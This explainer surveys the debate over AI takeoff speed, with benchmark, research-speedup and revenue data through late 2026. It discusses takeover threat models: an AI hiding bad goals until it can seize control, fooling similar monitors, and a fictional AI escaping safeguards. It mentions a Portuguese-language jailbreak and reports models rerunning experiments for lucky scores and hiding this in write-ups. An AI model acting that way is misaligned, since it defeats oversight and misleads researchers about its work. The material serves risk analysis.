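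Safeguards can also fail when the AI has no plan at all. In late 2022, companies trained their models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes. In 2024, users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show how narrowly such training can apply. (The sharp left turn is a more drastic version of the same worry.)

Yudkowsky gave his best-known defense of the argument in August 2025, in the comments under MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. He imagined a city raising a dragon. Once the dragon can burn the city down, the citizens depend on whatever they learned from it as a harmless baby. He argued that nothing essential would change if the dragon matured in a decade instead of a day, or if there were a hundred dragons growing at different rates, each with an owner who believed it was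 loyal. The citizens would still have to get from dragons that can't kill them to dragons that can, and they could still be wrong about how the lessons carry over.

He made the same point in a comment under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, where he complained that some readers always take it for a claim about hard takeoffs or a single dominant AI.

The comparison establishes that there is a first time the dragon can burn the city, however slowly that time approaches, but not how much the dragon changes around then. If the dragon grows slowly, the citizens can study one that is almost large enough to burn the city, and they should learn more from it than from a hatchling. But slow growth can't remove the change in incentives, since a dragon that wants to burn the city has a reason to wait until it can.

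### What earlier tries can teach

Christiano accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time they run an AI that could take over. But he doesn't accept that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The dragon comparison supports only the first claim. Christiano has complained that Yudkowsky often shifts from one to the other. His complaint appears in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a post that collects similar objections from several critics of the book.

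Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who argued against Yudkowsky in the dragon exchange, made a similar objection. He argued that a difference between the test and the real situation matters only if it affects whether the method works. A machine built in America, for example, usually works in Australia.

Shlegeris also distinguished the level of ability at which AIs start wanting to take over from the level at which they could. If they start plotting while still much weaker than people, developers can catch them and test which remedies work. If they start only after they are far better than people at everything, developers will for a while have extremely capable AIs that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that the two levels are close together.

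Takeoff speed matters here because it determines how long developers have between the two levels. Suppose getting from the first to the second requires a tenfold increase in the computing power behind the best AI, counting better algorithms as extra computing power. If that increase takes a month rather than two years, developers have only a month to experiment.

Yudkowsky replied with an invented example in which two dozen things change between AIs whose failures people survive and AIs whose failures they don't. Developers notice twelve changes early and provoke six more on purpose. Two thirds of their solutions still work after the remaining six changes, but the rest fail and everybody dies.

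A reader objected that two thirds should be plenty if the solutions back one another up. The difference is enormous. Take six safeguards, each with an independent two-in-three chance of surviving. If all six have to work, the chance of success is

(2/3)⁶ ≈ 9%.

If one is enough, it is

1 − (1/3)⁶ ≈ 99.9%.

Neither figure is realistic. A company can shut an AI down if any one of several monitors raises an alarm, so some safeguards back each other up. But an AI clever enough to fool one monitor can probably fool similar ones, so the monitors may all fail together.

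Another commenter asked why two dozen things should change at once if progress is gradual. Yudkowsky's examples included AI becoming smarter than any individual, AIs becoming smarter than humanity, and each generation of AI writing the next. In a slow takeoff these could happen years apart, so developers could deal with them one at a time. Yudkowsky also argued that even if a problem *could* have shown up in weaker systems, people still die if they fail to infer "one key truth". That worry is reasonable, but it concerns developers' competence, and competent developers have a better chance if they have more time.

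### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

Clara Collier made the most widely discussed version of the objection in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book for the magazine *Asterisk*. She originally wrote that the idea of an intelligence explosion was "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book, though Yudkowsky and Soares gave it only two sentences in the introduction. She also thought that if progress is continuous, people will have more than one chance to align superintelligence.

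Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He agreed that MIRI had talked about runaway self-improvement since its early days, but said he had learned from the book that the case for danger doesn't depend on it. The book's fictional AI, Sable, takes over the planet without an intelligence explosion, which happens only afterward. According to another reader, Sable considers improving itself before the takeover but decides against it because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem.

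Harms compared superintelligence to an asteroid that people detect too late to try deflecting twice. Their experience with spacecraft would be highly relevant, but they would still have only one chance, because failure would be global, lethal and irreversible. He therefore thought Collier was wrong to say that Yudkowsky considers present alignment work irrelevant, and guessed that Yudkowsky considers it insufficient.

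Collier replied in the comments and withdrew part of her objection. In several drafts, she had tried to distinguish an intelligence explosion from a fast takeoff and a radical discontinuity, but she then chose "the most extreme formulation", which she agreed was not accurate. Her review now uses "fast takeoff" instead and includes Yudkowsky's denial that his arguments depend on one.

She still held that the book's conclusion needs some kind of radical discontinuity between the first AGI and earlier systems. She would have agreed with a book called *If Anyone Builds It, There's an Unacceptably High Chance We Might All Die*, but Yudkowsky and Soares had set out to show that no current plan can work.

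Part of the disagreement was about what "it" means. Harms defined it as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. Collier replied that such an AI can take over by definition, but that nobody has shown that every misaligned superintelligence could do so. She expects there to be a wide range of ability in which AIs surpass human experts but still can't defeat humanity alone. For example, designing a biological weapon might take many slow laboratory experiments, however intelligent the designer is. The outcome in that range would depend on how people and other AIs respond.

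Collier also thought the story of Sable was more abrupt than its authors admit. In the story, engineers leave Sable to think overnight for sixteen hours. It starts thinking in something like a new language, which gets past the safeguards, and it works out how to escape. A defender answered that earlier AIs in the story had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that the technical advances behind Sable are about as large as those between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Another reader conceded that the story contains a sudden jump in ability that breaks the company's oversight, but thought the story didn't need one, since a training update might scramble an AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making the AI more capable.

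That seems right, so the story can't settle much either way. Harms showed that the danger doesn't depend on runaway self-improvement. Collier's remaining objection is stronger, because showing that gradual progress *might* end in catastrophe isn't enough to support the book's claim that everyone dies. Harms himself wrote that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

### MacAskill and the period in between

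*What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* includes criticism from the philosopher William MacAskill, who thought the book skipped the crucial period between current models and vastly superhuman AI. He accepts that AI might get from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years, but he sees no good argument for a sudden leap. In his view, people would therefore not have to align superintelligence by themselves. They would align an AI slightly below human level, which would help them align one at human level, and both would help align the next.

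Dividing the transition into more handovers makes each one smaller but adds chances to fail. Suppose there are ten handovers, and a single failure ruins everything after it. If each succeeds 95% of the time, all ten succeed about 60% of the time. At 99% each, they all succeed about 90% of the time. Ten handovers are safer than one leap with a 50% chance of success only if each handover succeeds more than about 93% of the time. MacAskill's plan looks better than this if developers can detect a failed handover and repeat it, and worse if a misaligned AI can sabotage its successors without anyone noticing.

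Rob Bensinger of MIRI published a reply on September 27, 2025. He too said the real view was that present work is insufficient, not irrelevant. He also argued that nobody could be more than 90% confident that everything that has to go right will, which leaves at least a 10% chance that a race to superintelligence ends in ruin.

MacAskill answered that neither the book's argument nor his objection to it was about a 10% chance of ruin. He puts the risk at roughly 1–10% and wants to reduce it in many ways, including measures to slow an intelligence explosion. He also asked how anyone can be so confident that present work, if it is merely insufficient, will stay insufficient even with help from AIs close to human level and the time gained by keeping them under control.

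Neither Harms nor Bensinger answers that question convincingly. The best available answer is that people will waste the opportunity. In *Max Harms's Shortform*, Harms thought that one of the main differences between people like him and people like MacAskill was how incompetent they expect humans to be. This is a plausible reason for pessimism, but it is a judgment about companies and governments that could change if they behaved better.

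### Warnings, help and time

A gradual takeoff leaves several parts of the book's argument intact. There will still be a first AI that could take over. If it has bad goals, it has a reason to hide them until it can take over, and its developers can't safely test what it would do with a real opportunity. Christiano's recent warnings also show that someone can expect a gradual takeoff and still consider the danger high.

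The book's pessimism about learning from smaller failures is less justified if takeoff is gradual. Many safeguards can break at once when abilities jump, but with slow growth the safeguards may break one or two at a time, before any failure is fatal. Some AIs might attempt a takeover with a 1% chance of success, which would be a very clear warning. A patient AI wouldn't, so the warnings would come mostly from reckless or incompetent AIs, and fixes for those AIs might not work on patient, competent ones.

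People also have to act on the warnings. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that researchers in a slow takeoff may take many small steps without carefully evaluating the risk of each. The evidence so far is mixed. In 2026, more than 1,300 AI company employees signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress, according to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter. Warnings had evidently reached the people building AI, but the statement only asked for help with a slowdown.

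Help from intermediate systems could make a larger difference, if those systems are trustworthy. In the discussion under *The Problem*, one critic gave about a 60% chance that AIs won't scheme in most situations until somewhat after they surpass top experts at nearly everything. The critic gave a roughly 35% chance that this happens and that people also have enough time to hand alignment research over to such AIs successfully. These are guesses, but anyone arguing that doom is nearly certain has to explain why the probabilities should be close to zero.

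Of the benefits of a gradual takeoff, extra time depends most on how long the takeoff lasts. Another comment in the same discussion estimated that three years with AIs near human level would make a takeover about three times less likely, but a takeoff without any jump might not last that long. MacAskill's best guess is that fully automated AI research would fit three to five years of progress into one. The takeoff in *AI 2027* is far faster, also with no single leap. At that pace, developers could see every intermediate system but have only weeks to study each one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which MacAskill co-wrote, warns that people may face many hard-to-reverse decisions in rapid succession.

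Yudkowsky and Soares still care about speed, even though they say it doesn't affect the outcome. They compare waiting for AI to surpass people at every task to watching early hominids make fire and asking to be woken when they are halfway to the Moon. Getting halfway took millions of years, and the rest of the trip took two days.

### Whether the argument is new

Versions of the argument that don't depend on a fast takeoff predate modern chatbots. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagined AI becoming gradually more capable over years and decades. In his scenario, it gets easier to make AIs behave as people want, until one is strong enough to stop cooperating. Yudkowsky's 2021 example of an AI that waits until it can conceal everything works the same way.

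In his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky wrote that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that item doesn't mention speed. In a separate item, he wrote that rapid gains in ability seem likely and could break many safeguards at the same time. Soares's essay on the sharp left turn, from the same year, relied much more on a jump in ability.

Collier and Harms disagreed about the earlier history. Collier wrote that in 2006 Yudkowsky expected an AI's values to change suddenly and drastically as it improved itself. Harms didn't remember this ever being the argument. As he recalled it, the problem was that nobody knew how to write down the right values or design a process that would arrive at them.

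*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* (2025) says that Yudkowsky and Soares tried to adopt a broader picture in the book but still seem to reason within their old one, which involved a sudden takeoff. Alexander had a similar impression, writing in his review that they seem to imagine a single AI going "from zero to scary" too fast for anyone to notice. He couldn't explain why, so he referred readers to Soares's essay.

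So Yudkowsky and Soares didn't invent the before-and-after argument to explain away gradual progress in language models, but it now has to support more of the case for danger. In 2022 Yudkowsky could also point to rapid gains as a reason to expect many safeguards to fail together. Without rapid gains, he needs another reason to think that developers who can watch their methods fail one at a time will almost certainly not learn enough.

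## How smooth AI progress has been

Some measures of language model progress have risen in a nearly straight line, others stayed near zero for years and then rose sharply, and several changed pace in 2024 or 2026. People on both sides of the takeoff debate still usually assume that progress has been gradual, and argue only about what this implies.

### Smooth loss and sudden success

During pretraining, developers track a model's loss, the average of −log *p* for the true next fragment. Loss falls very regularly as models grow, but success on a whole task doesn't have to follow the same curve. If a correct answer is *n* fragments long and the model's average loss on them is *L*, measured with natural logarithms, the model writes the whole answer correctly with probability

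e^(−*nL*).

Suppose an answer has ten fragments and each new model has half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Loss per fragment | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.005% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 29% |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 54% |

On a test that counts only fully correct answers, the first two models would score close to zero and later models would improve rapidly, even though the loss fell by the same proportion from each model to the next.

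The dispute over "emergent abilities" was largely about this effect. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used the term for abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small ones. Their examples included arithmetic problems on which models scored near zero up to a certain size and then improved quickly. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. More than 92% of the examples they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved one of two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. When they scored arithmetic by how far an answer was from the right one, digit by digit, the models improved steadily as they got larger.

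Partial credit doesn't remove every jump. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that, even with continuous scoring, models did no better than guessing on some tests until their loss fell below a particular level. A partly correct answer can also be useless. A program with one wrong line may not run, so the steep curve from all-or-nothing scoring is sometimes the one that matters.

Test conditions can create jumps too. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on a public set of ARC puzzles when the testing software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and 38.3% when the software kept the reasoning and condensed old material instead of deleting it. More generally, Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does, so nobody can be sure that one five-point gain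 is as large as another.

Jumps on single tasks don't help much in deciding between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views. If tasks jump at different times, their average still rises smoothly, as Christiano's view requires. An abrupt takeoff would make many tasks jump together. A broad average is more likely to show this, though Yudkowsky warned in 2021 that the decisive system might improve fastest on tasks few people were measuring.

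### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity by how many years early progress arrived. Suppose a measure is at 600 and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new invention takes it to 800. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

The researchers examined 38 trends, from bridge spans to chess programs, choosing most of them because a jump seemed likely. They found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to at least a century. Many of these followed trends too irregular to extrapolate confidently. Only ten events produced jumps of a century or more that clearly broke from the earlier trend, and these jumps appeared in 12 of the 38 trends. Because the researchers were looking for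 jumps, these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an average.

Nuclear weapons arrived about 7,000 years ahead of the previous trend in explosive power per unit of weight. The best chess programs never jumped even ten years ahead of their trend between 1984 and 2018. AlexNet didn't jump that far ahead in image recognition either, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

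*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains how a threshold can turn steady progress into a jump. Airplanes got faster from 1903 on, but ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when a plane could fly that far without stopping. It crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. If the Wright brothers' first plane could have flown that far, its speed of 30 miles an hour would have put it only about six years of progress ahead of ships. Grace thinks someone watching rockets improve could have predicted that the first intercontinental missiles would cause a similar jump.

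The size of a jump also depends on which curve is fitted to the earlier data. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship size had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years early if it had been following a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. Runaway self-improvement could likewise look like a break from an exponential trend but a continuation of a hyperbolic one.

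The study supports Christiano's starting assumption, because clear jumps were uncommon even where the researchers expected them. Yudkowsky can reply that AI resembles exceptions such as nuclear weapons, which depended on a chain reaction with a threshold. His theory of AI also involves such a reaction, but whether AI works that way is what he and Christiano disagree about.

### A steeper line since 2024

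Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The best score among models without long reasoning rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to early 2025. Among reasoning models, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The 13 reasoning models that set records through June 2026 all lie within about two points of a straight line, and two points is less than two months of progress at that rate.

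The switch to reasoning models brought a jump in scores as well as a change of slope. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6, while the record three months earlier was 130.0. By AI Impacts' method, this is a discontinuity of about ten months if the earlier rate was 6 points a year, or about two years at the 3 points a year by which the record had actually risen since GPT-4. Both are far below ten years, but that is a demanding standard for such a young technology. Ten years at 6 points a year is 60 points, more than the gap between Meta's small LLaMA-7B model of February 2023 and GPT-5.

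Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four measures to check whether the change of pace was real. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to the early part of each record and compared how well each curve predicted the later results. Progress had sped up on three measures: the index, a set of mathematics tests, and the length of the programming tasks that AI can do. Two separate straight lines, one for each type of model, predicted these best overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. Progress had not accelerated on the fourth measure, WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. Epoch cautions that the three measures that sped up cover mostly mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

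This is a real change of slope, though probably smaller than the kind that Shulman and Yudkowsky had agreed would favor Yudkowsky's view. Epoch also couldn't separate the effect of the new training from that of the extra thinking time that came with it. The two years after o1 fit the gradual view quite well, since people who held it would have expected occasional changes of slope, followed by regular progress as companies exploited each new method.

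The task-length measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the time people need for tasks that a model can complete half of the time. According to *METR Time Horizons*, that length had been doubling every seven months but doubled about every three and a half months among newer models, which means it grew roughly tenfold a year instead of threefold. Understanding AI points out that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so nobody could tell how much of the latest acceleration was a statistical artifact. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still describes the abilities relevant to AI R&D as getting harder to measure.

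Progress on paid work has been less smooth. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 16.1%, although Anthropic released them 12 days apart and they differ by less than 5 points on Epoch's index.

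Revenue growth can seem to accelerate because a faster-growing company makes up more of the total. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd puts the growth of leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, and Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose one company has 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another has the rest and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third, although neither company has sped up. Christiano had expected large and growing revenue before takeoff, so the revenue growth counts in his favor. In Byrnes's scenario, revenue from language models has no bearing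 on the team that builds superintelligence.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

An index of test scores can't show why progress has sped up. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for the reason inside one company, using unusually detailed internal data. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

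Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the method. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis choices gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

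*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that guess is right, AI makes progress roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, depending on how its effect is combined with the other causes. In the earlier example, where each improvement leads to *r* more, this corresponds to an *r* of about 0.4. That is well below the runaway point of 1, though *r* is higher if many follow-on improvements are still on the way. A single measurement also can't show how quickly *r* is rising.

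Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could also be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He argues that scores from unreleased models rule out that reading because they keep rising faster. He was surprised that so many people were surprised. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

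A small experiment avoids some of the problems with test scores. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, a model released four months later, and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. However, the experiment covered only one task, and its result is easy to measure.

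Christiano predicted this kind of partial automation, which speeds up research by degrees, in 2021. Yudkowsky made no forecast about it. The finding makes a gradual onset look more likely, but also a fast finish, since the feedback that Yudkowsky described in 2008 now exists in a weak form. It is much less relevant to Soares's sharp left turn, which doesn't depend on AI doing AI research.

A gradual change can still surprise people. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

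### A year of discoveries

In April 2025, Patel asked why language models, which had memorized so much, hadn't made a single new discovery as far as he knew. Nineteen months later, in November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Measured by famous problems solved, this progress was extremely abrupt.

*Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for changes of slope in longer records. Its data end in August 2026, three months before that proof. By then, AI had helped solve three mathematics problems from well-known lists that year. Alpöge and Claude Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old claim about when equations built from polynomials can be reversed. An OpenAI system constructed a group, a kind of algebraic structure, with a property that no known group had. A person working with GPT-5.4 Pro settled the third problem, in number theory.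 The lists are so short that three solutions are only weak evidence of acceleration. The number of new combinatorics papers doubled between January and July, but not every paper contains a discovery.

Disclosures of software flaws show a much clearer break. The maintainers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Disclosures for the web browser Firefox rose from 210 to 342 between the same two periods. The number of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited has so far risen much less.

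Progress in making algorithms faster did not clearly accelerate in any of seven records. They included the chess program Stockfish, which gains about 50 rating points a year on fixed hardware, and a public contest to train a small language model quickly. AI contributed a fairly small share of the contest's total gain. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, and people may simply have spent far more on searching for software flaws.

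The mathematical results resemble the first transatlantic flight. An AI that gets steadily better at mathematics adds nothing new until it can solve problems that people haven't solved. New results can then come quickly even if its ability hasn't jumped. The run of proofs is therefore compatible with gradual progress, though few gradualists predicted its date. Yudkowsky had expected AI to move quickly from ordinary human ability to the level of the best scientists, and in mathematics it moved through the human range faster than Christiano's view would suggest. The algorithm records support the gradual view, because an abrupt takeoff through software would presumably have to show up in them or in the companies' private versions.

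### Inventing a training method

Epoch tested invention more directly in October 2026. The target was a method from Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) for dealing with sparse feedback in outcome-based reinforcement learning. In addition to the score, the method uses written information, such as error messages, to identify why an attempt failed.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had to invent a training technique that beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and neither had seen the human method used for comparison. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its technique made training much slower, and correcting for that reduced the figure to 15%. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

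Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until luck produced a better score, and hid or played down the reruns in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably seen it in training. This suggests that they have trouble carrying out ideas, not just coming up with them.

One test of two models is limited evidence, and the comparison sets a high bar for the AIs because Epoch chose a human method that had worked, whereas most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Evaluations and Measurement* describes a Princeton project called CRUX, in which agents wrote research papers that human researchers graded and rejected.

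METR's twofold estimate is consistent with this, because AI can save researchers a great deal of time by running known procedures well, even if it doesn't supply the main ideas. For example, The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later training of a smaller model from a fairly vague prompt.

Someone who expects an abrupt takeoff once AI gains a missing ability would have predicted high scores on ordinary tests and poor results at invention. If progress is gradual, AI should first be somewhat useful at invention and then improve with each generation. Sol's 15% fits gradual progress slightly better than Fable 5's 2% does. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the test, which would be more informative, since scores of 15%, 30% and 50% from successive models would be hard to reconcile with a missing ability that arrives all at once.

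### The gaps between developers

Progress could be smooth across the industry even if one company pulled away from the rest. Epoch's table of scores from the start of September 2026 can be used to check whether that had happened. The last column converts each gap into time at a rate of 14 points a year.

| Company | Best model | Score | Months behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
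| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | Less than 1 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 5 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 | 6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6 |

The difference between the first two is well within the margin of error. The record also changed hands five times between September 2024 and June 2026, passing among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. But models with similar scores can perform differently at real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two models that led the index in November on Epoch's own work. Neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, and OpenAI's Astra scored 17 points below Anthropic's Fable, although the two were about level on the index.

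Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, usually trail Epoch's trend line by a few months. DeepSeek's R1 came out about two months after the line reached R1's score. For Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, the delay was about six months.

A company with an unreleased model could have a larger lead than the public can see, but OpenAI nearly matched at least one of the most important abilities of Anthropic's Mythos before the public could use Mythos. In April 2026 Anthropic was withholding the model from the public, partly because of its skill at cyberattacks. Later that month OpenAI released GPT-5.5, and Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that British government testers found it similarly capable at such attacks, though slightly worse.

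Hanson would have expected so many close competitors. Yudkowsky allowed that imitators could appear before the decisive system, and in his fastest scenarios a lead of weeks would be enough. So the small gaps between competitors are evidence against a localized takeoff mainly if takeoff lasts many months. Byrnes expects the winner to come from outside this table.

Leading developers also seem to be trying to keep the benefits of AI research to themselves. According to its documentation, Anthropic limits how much Fable 5 helps customers develop frontier language models, so its researchers may have help that rivals can't buy. Hanson's imaginary UberTool kept its tools private for the same reason. If the difference between METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers is real, each year Anthropic gains roughly half a year of progress on the field, measured at the old pace. That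 could produce a clear leader fairly soon, but it is far short of one project progressing faster than the rest of the world combined.

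## How far gradual progress should lower belief in abrupt takeoff

Steady progress and close competitors are more likely if takeoff is gradual, but that doesn't determine how much seeing them should lower belief in abrupt takeoff. In a 2023 online exchange with Byrnes, Christiano proposed a way to calculate this. He used revenue rather than test scores as a rough measure of how much AI changes the world before takeoff.

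"Abrupt" in his calculation refers to a discontinuity in AI's impact, not to speed. An abrupt takeoff begins while AI is still a fairly small part of the economy, whereas a gradual one begins only after AI systems earn tens of trillions of dollars a year.

### Counting in factors of ten

Christiano guessed that people who expect an abrupt takeoff would put AI's annual revenue just beforehand between $10 million and $10 trillion. The low end is about what ten people in a basement might earn, and the high end is just below what the gradual view predicts. The range spans six factors of ten, and he treated takeoff as equally likely to happen in each. On the gradual view, revenue has to pass through all six before takeoff.

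Suppose revenue reaches *R* dollars a year and no takeoff has begun. The chance of getting that far, if takeoff is abrupt, is

(13 − log₁₀ *R*) ÷ 6,

where 13 stands for $10 trillion, or 10¹³. If takeoff is gradual, the chance is 1. Dividing the second by the first gives the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the observation is under the gradual view. At $100 billion, or 10¹¹, the formula gives 2 ÷ 6, so the ratio is 3. Someone who started with even odds should now favor gradual takeoff by 3 to 1, which leaves 25% for abrupt takeoff.

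| Revenue per year without takeoff | Chance if takeoff is abrupt | Factor in favor of gradual | Belief in abrupt takeoff, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| $1 billion | 2/3 | 1.5 | 40% |
| $10 billion | 1/2 | 2 | 33% |
| $100 billion | 1/3 | 3 | 25% |
| $1 trillion | 1/6 | 6 | 14% |

Christiano estimated that large general-purpose models would earn about $1 billion in 2023, so he thought people should already have updated against abrupt takeoff by a factor of 1.5. He complained that fast-takeoff proponents weren't acknowledging this, and said Yudkowsky in particular had frustrated him.

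Until a takeoff happens, gradual progress can only count against the abrupt view. Christiano thought this was unavoidable, and compared it to a disagreement between Alice, who expects the world to end on a fixed date, and Bob, who expects it to end at some random time before then. Bob's view becomes less likely each day the world doesn't end. But an early end would immediately prove him right, so the test is not biased against him.

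### AI revenue in late 2026

In 2023 Christiano thought revenue was on track to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner. By late 2026 two companies alone were earning more than ten times that.

Anthropic's figures are firmer because it had to file them with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. Its prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), which matches the first half of the year. An amended filing added $17 billion for the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). At the end of October, the company's run rate was about $81 billion (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*). A run rate extends the revenue of a short period, such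 as a month, to a full year. If the fourth quarter comes in at that rate, Anthropic's 2026 revenue will be about $54 billion.

According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, OpenAI's run rate was roughly $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. The two companies' run rates, measured a month apart, add up to $131 billion. Their combined revenue for 2026 will probably be a little under $100 billion, since both were smaller earlier in the year.

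The sum mixes two ways of counting revenue. When a customer pays $100 for AI through a cloud company, Anthropic records the full $100 and treats the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explains that news outlets had reported $70 billion for OpenAI in September because investors wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's. With that figure, the total is $151 billion. Christiano warned in 2023 that revenue depends on unimportant accounting questions like this one.

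Market researchers also count different things. *AI Market to Grow 63% to $64 Billion by 2026* (2026) gives Gartner's forecast of customer spending on AI platforms and models. Omdia expects AI software as a whole to bring in more than $200 billion this year, according to EconoTimes' *AI Software Revenue to Top $200 Billion in 2026, Omdia Forecasts* (2026).

| Measure of AI revenue in 2026 | Amount per year | Factor in favor of gradual | Belief in abrupt takeoff, starting from 50% |
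|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner: AI platforms and models | $64 billion | 2.7 | 27% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, run rates | $131 billion | 3.2 | 24% |
| The same, with OpenAI counted Anthropic's way | $151 billion | 3.3 | 23% |
| Omdia: AI software | $200 billion | 3.5 | 22% |

Which amount we use hardly matters, because the largest is about three times the smallest and Christiano's scale is in factors of ten. A round $100 billion is accurate enough for what follows.

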